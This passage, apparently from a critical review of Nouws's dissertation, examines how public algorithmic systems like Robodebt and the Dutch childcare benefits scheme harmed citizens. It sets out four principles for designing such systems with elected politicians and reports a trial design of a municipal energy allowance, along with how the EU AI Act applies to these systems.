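All four cases are also extreme and ended in scandal. Nouws did not compare them with systems that had similar design processes and harmed nobody, so the cases cannot show how much poor coordination or a missing mandate raises the risk. He also recognises the danger of hindsight. Dividing by 26 looks absurd in hindsight, but a designer has to spot such a mistake among hundreds of choices that turn out to be harmless.

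Part of the causal chain is true almost by definition. A false accusation is already an unfair decision in a concrete case, and someone who cannot contest a decision is already partly trapped. The account therefore explains less than it seems to, though it helps an investigator see what kind of wrong a citizen has suffered. The DUO case fits algorithmic Kafka least well, because many students went to court and won.

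Nouws reports that the social policy scholar Peter Whiteford considers Robodebt's use of yearly income a deliberate choice by a government that wanted to save money, whereas another researcher, Whelan, blames bad design. If Whiteford is right, a hazard analysis would probably have changed little, because the people in charge already knew that the averages would differ from real incomes. A clearer political mandate would not have helped either, since the designers were doing what the government wanted. The childcare benefits scandal raises the same problem, because Dutch politicians had pressed for strict fraud control and the courts long accepted the tax office's harsh reading of the law. Citizens in both countries needed protection from their elected governments as well as from the designers, which is a reason to demand that public algorithmic systems respect the rule of law in addition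 to having democratic support.

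## 2026: four design principles and a trial in one municipality

The proposal in the last part of Nouws's dissertation has to secure democratic support for the choices built into a system and also protect citizens when a majority wants a harsh one. He takes the basic division of work from the American philosopher John Dewey, who argued in 1927 that the public should set the goals and limits of government action and leave experts to find solutions within them. For Dewey, the public consists of everyone affected by the indirect consequences of what others do. A municipality can hardly put all those people in charge of a software project, so Nouws gives their role to elected representatives.

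### Who decides what

In the proposal, politicians act as "representative designers" who state what a system should achieve and what it must never do. In a municipality, council members do this. An executive agency has no elected body of its own, so it would turn to policymakers at its ministry. A mixed team of civil servants, the "system-level designers", then writes the socio-technical specification, which describes the software, rules and people in the system and how they interact. Specialists build the separate parts on assignment from the team. For example, a data scientist might write the code and a policy officer the work instructions.

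The team, which is new, would take over the coordination that had fallen to IT staff by default and let the specialists work at their own pace. It would remain for as long as the system runs, so that someone notices when a change in one part causes problems in another.

Four principles set out the rules:

1. The organisation makes a team responsible for the specification. The members' expertise has to match the parts of the system, so a system that pays benefits needs somebody who knows benefits policy as well as somebody who knows the data.
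2. The specification has to meet formal conditions. The team shows the parts and their interactions in an agreed form, compares several alternatives, gives reasons for its choices and checks each alternative for the four forms of arbitrary conduct. The organisation attaches consequences to choices that fall short.
3. Politicians and the team respond to each other's written work. The politicians supply goals and limits, and the team answers with a "design advice" that explains the alternatives, the critical choices in each and what might follow from them.
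4. Checks and balances keep any one designer from dominating. The team aims for consensus, one member decides if it fails, and every member may add a separate opinion to the advice. The organisation may hire outside parties to build components but not to do the system-level design. Politicians have the last word on the specification and judge whether it respects their goals and limits.

The conditions in the second principle come from Dutch administrative law, which requires public bodies to give sound reasons for a decision and to weigh the interests involved carefully. Officials must already do this when they make a decision about an individual citizen. Nouws asks them to do the same for design choices, which affect many citizens at once.

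The ban on outsourcing is a response to suppliers who had been translating policy into code with little supervision. But a supplier that builds one component still has to interpret its assignment, so the ban helps only if the team can specify precisely enough what the component should do.

Giving politicians the last word is riskier, because a council majority could approve a system like Robodebt over the team's objections. Nouws acknowledges the tension between majority rule and the protection of minorities, but leaves it to each country's constitutional arrangements. Within his four principles, the main safeguards against such a majority are the check for arbitrary conduct and the separate opinions. Neither can stop a determined council, but they would leave a written warning that a court or a later inquiry could use.

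### Designing an energy allowance

Nouws tested whether people could work this way by asking politicians and civil servants of a Dutch municipality to design a fictional system. In the assignment, the national government wants municipalities to pay an allowance to households that can no longer afford their energy bills. The municipality has to reach every eligible household but does not know which ones they are. It has money for the programme, a national policy document specifying which types of household should receive how much, and data on incomes, ages, household size and other benefits.

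Three politicians took part, two from the Green party GroenLinks and one from the Socialist Party. The civil servants were an information strategist, a policymaker for social affairs and the chief information officer. A privacy officer and an application architect had also agreed to join but could not attend the rescheduled session. The team therefore had no compliance specialist, and its members often guessed aloud what the privacy officer would have said.

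The two groups never met. They worked in turn and saw only each other's written results:

| Session | Participants | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Three politicians | 1½ hours | Four goals and four limits, in order of priority |
| 2 | Three civil servants | 3 hours | Three alternatives, two system maps and an advice |
| 3 | Two politicians | 1½ hours | Eight questions about the advice |
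| 4 | Two civil servants | 1 hour | No changes to the advice |

The politicians' first goal was *menselijke maat*, literally "human measure", a Dutch expression for treating people according to their circumstances. After some debate, they placed it above the purpose of the allowance, which was to compensate low-income households for high energy prices. They also wanted the system to be efficient, useful, and clear enough for people to object to a decision or exercise their data protection rights. They ruled out violating residents' rights, exposing residents to disproportionate risks, using the system for any other purpose, and outsourcing.

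The civil servants then had to draw a system map for each alternative, with squares for technology, triangles for rules and other institutions, circles for people, and arrows for the interactions between them. In one example from their instructions, a work instruction (triangle) directs a clerk at the counter (circle), who uses a dashboard (square). Even a map this small can prompt someone to ask what the clerk is instructed to do when the dashboard is wrong, which can't be learned from the dashboard's code.

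They came up with three ways to pay the allowance. The municipality could use its existing data to find eligible households and pay them without an application. It could wait for residents to apply and check their applications. Or it could do both, paying the households it could identify and letting everyone else apply. Automatic payment misses people whose records are incomplete or out of date, while an application procedure misses people who never hear of the allowance or cannot complete the form. The civil servants preferred the combination because they did not fully trust the data.

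### A shared picture

Drawing the maps helped the civil servants understand one another. The policymaker had assumed that colleagues would check applications by hand. The other two used the map to explain that software could do it and that they saw no other feasible way to handle so many applications. The policymaker said afterwards that the map had clearly shown how different policy choices would affect the whole system, but the information strategist found that it gave only limited help in forming arguments for design choices.

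The exchange about checking ended with two technically minded colleagues persuading the policy specialist that automation was the only option. Nouws reasonably counts this as a misunderstanding resolved, but it also resembles the projects he studied earlier, which IT teams had led. In their maps, too, the civil servants began with the technology, drew more technical components than rules and described the technical components in more detail. This may be partly because they were required to include an algorithm in at least two alternatives.

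The three politicians liked having to write down goals and limits. One said that the debate was "on a deeper level" than the usual argument about whether a system discriminates, and another thought the council should debate like this more often. They also recognised their goals in the alternatives. However, all three belonged to left-wing parties and settled their priorities in about ten minutes. They expected a harder debate if other parties took part.

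### What the team left unfinished

The civil servants ran out of time and never mapped the combined system they recommended. They discussed many reasons for their choices but wrote down only a few. They also had no time for the separate opinions that the fourth principle allows.

They checked their designs against the four forms of arbitrary conduct and concluded that they had dealt with all of them. They based this conclusion largely on the objection procedure, which they had included because the law requires one. They did not work out how it would operate, or how an official would judge an objection to a decision made by software. The DUO case had shown that this is a serious gap. Nouws (2024), in *Institutionalizing feedback loops in the design process of public algorithmic systems*, had already argued that impact assessments and algorithm registers provide information but do not guarantee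 that citizens can meaningfully contest a system. For that, an organisation has to feed objections back into the design, and the triangle labelled "objection procedure" in their designs did not provide for this.

When the politicians saw the advice, they asked some good questions about what the combined system would look like, how accurate automatic payment would be, whether it could include a feedback loop and whether the council would hear how the system performed in practice. The advice also warned that the design did not account for residents' savings and fixed-price energy contracts, so the municipality might pay people who did not need the money. None of the politicians' eight questions was about this problem, although deciding who deserves public money is the kind of choice the proposal reserves for politicians.

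The civil servants saw no reason to revise their advice. One of them said they had made "a conscious choice" for the combined system, even though the council members had just asked what that system was. The politicians had not changed their goals or limits either. Nouws had expected each group to learn from the other and improve its own work, but both mostly looked for faults in the other's. He suggests this was because they held stereotypes of each other, had too little time and knew that nobody would ever build the system.

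The goals themselves may have been another reason. The politicians concluded that both mapped alternatives satisfied all the goals. A goal that fits both paying people automatically and making them apply gives a designer little direction and a politician little reason to revise it. The real political question was how much responsibility to place on the citizen. The alternatives made this question clear, but the politicians responded by asking for more ways to inform residents, which the civil servants considered inefficient.

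Exchanging documents also left each group unaware of the other's reasons. The civil servants thought it strange to rank human measure above the purpose of the allowance. They did not know that the politicians had debated this ranking with earlier harmful algorithms in mind. A short conversation might have cleared this up, and the politicians did ask for a spoken explanation of the maps.

These results come from six people in one municipality, two of whom dropped out. The trial did not involve a real system, and no comparison group designed the same allowance in the usual way. No citizens took part, because Nouws assumed that council members would speak for them, so nobody asked a low-income household whether it could follow the application procedure. He describes the test as exploratory and thinks the results apply at best to other medium-sized Dutch municipalities.

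Even so, he concludes that the team achieved the goal of better coordination. That goes too far, because coordination is meant to make the parts fit together, and no specialist built anything from the specification. The dissertation's abstract goes further and states that the new practices "will curb the emergence of algorithmic Kafka", but the trial did not measure harm to citizens. The trial does support a more modest claim, that colleagues from different departments who draw a system together can notice assumptions they would otherwise miss.

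### Do politicians belong in the design?

The civil servants accepted goals and limits from the council but did not want it to judge their design. In their view, politicians decide "what" and civil servants decide "how". They feared that council members would interfere with their expertise and slow the work down, and they felt uneasy even about asking politicians questions. The set-up may explain some of this unease. In a Dutch municipality, an alderman, who is a member of the local executive, normally stands between the council and the civil service, but Nouws had left the alderman out to test direct contact.

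The distinction between "what" and "how" is also hard to maintain for systems like these. In the childcare benefits scandal, the choice of training data for the risk model was a matter of "how", yet it helped determine which parents came under suspicion.

The objection that politicians lack the time and knowledge is harder to answer. One participating politician said before the trial that council colleagues often did not know enough to ask the right questions. After three hours on a single system, the same politician still did not feel confident enough to choose between the alternatives. At that rate, the 69 systems that Amsterdam has described in the national register would take each council member involved more than 200 hours. Nouws replies that politicians need to deal only with goals, limits and critical choices, which the team should prepare for them. He also observed that the politicians'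 need for information seemed insatiable, and that participants were not always aware of what they had already received.

A council would therefore have to be selective, but the four principles contain no rule for selecting systems. *The urban right to AI* (2026), a paper on AI in public spaces, answers a similar objection to involving residents. It proposes scaling the effort to the risk and comparing the cost of participation with the cost of a harmful system, and it does not expect residents to set technical parameters. The same reasoning works for council members. They should spend several evenings on a system that can reclaim thousands of euros from a family, but probably none on one that sorts incoming mail.

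In *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022), the political philosopher Johannes Himmelreich opposes the demand that more people take part in more decisions about AI. He argues that the demand does not answer a real need for legitimacy and that such participation duplicates existing forms of governance. In his view, it also uses resources in a way that leads to injustice, creates its own moral blind spots and is the wrong response to the injustices people hope to correct with it. He would prefer to make the administrative and executive side of government more democratic.

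Most of this does not apply to the Delft proposal, which is close to the alternative Himmelreich recommends. A municipality that decides who receives public money clearly owes its residents a justification, and the proposal relies on the council they have already elected. Nouws agrees with Himmelreich that reformers should start from existing institutions, but does not share the assumption that decisions made at the top will reach the designers unchanged. Robodebt shows why, since a parliament could support recovering overpaid benefits without ever learning how a program would calculate the debts.

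The point about resources does apply, as the hours in the trial show. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, reject eight common arguments against democratising AI as misconceptions, but they too accept that it may have drawbacks.

### What the law requires

Nouws considers the design team and the system map ready for use. He is more cautious about the role of politicians, and advises public bodies to explore how council members or members of parliament could set goals and limits as part of their existing work on laws and policies. No law requires public bodies to do any of this. They do have to meet the general duties of Dutch administrative law and comply with the GDPR, which requires an impact assessment before they process personal data in ways likely to put people at high risk.

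The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including AI that public authorities use to judge whether someone is eligible for essential benefits, or to reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. An authority that uses such a system must assign competent people to oversee it, register its use in an EU database and tell people when it helps to make a decision about them. The authority must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. That assessment has to describe how the authority will use the system, which groups it may affect, how it could harm them, and how oversight and complaints will work if things go wrong. A team that did this assessment properly would have to work out the objection procedure that the participants in the trial left vague.

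The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, gave public bodies more time to prepare by postponing the high-risk duties that were due in August 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new date is 2 December 2027 for benefits and the other uses that the Act lists, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

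The Act covers less than the Delft definition of a public algorithmic system, because it leaves out software that only carries out rules written by people. If the energy allowance depended on a program that compared recorded incomes with a fixed limit, the municipality would probably have no high-risk duties, and the same would be true of Robodebt's averaging. Even where the Act applies, it gives elected politicians no part in the assessment. A municipality can leave the work to its civil servants or hire a consultant, and the council does not have to set any goals.
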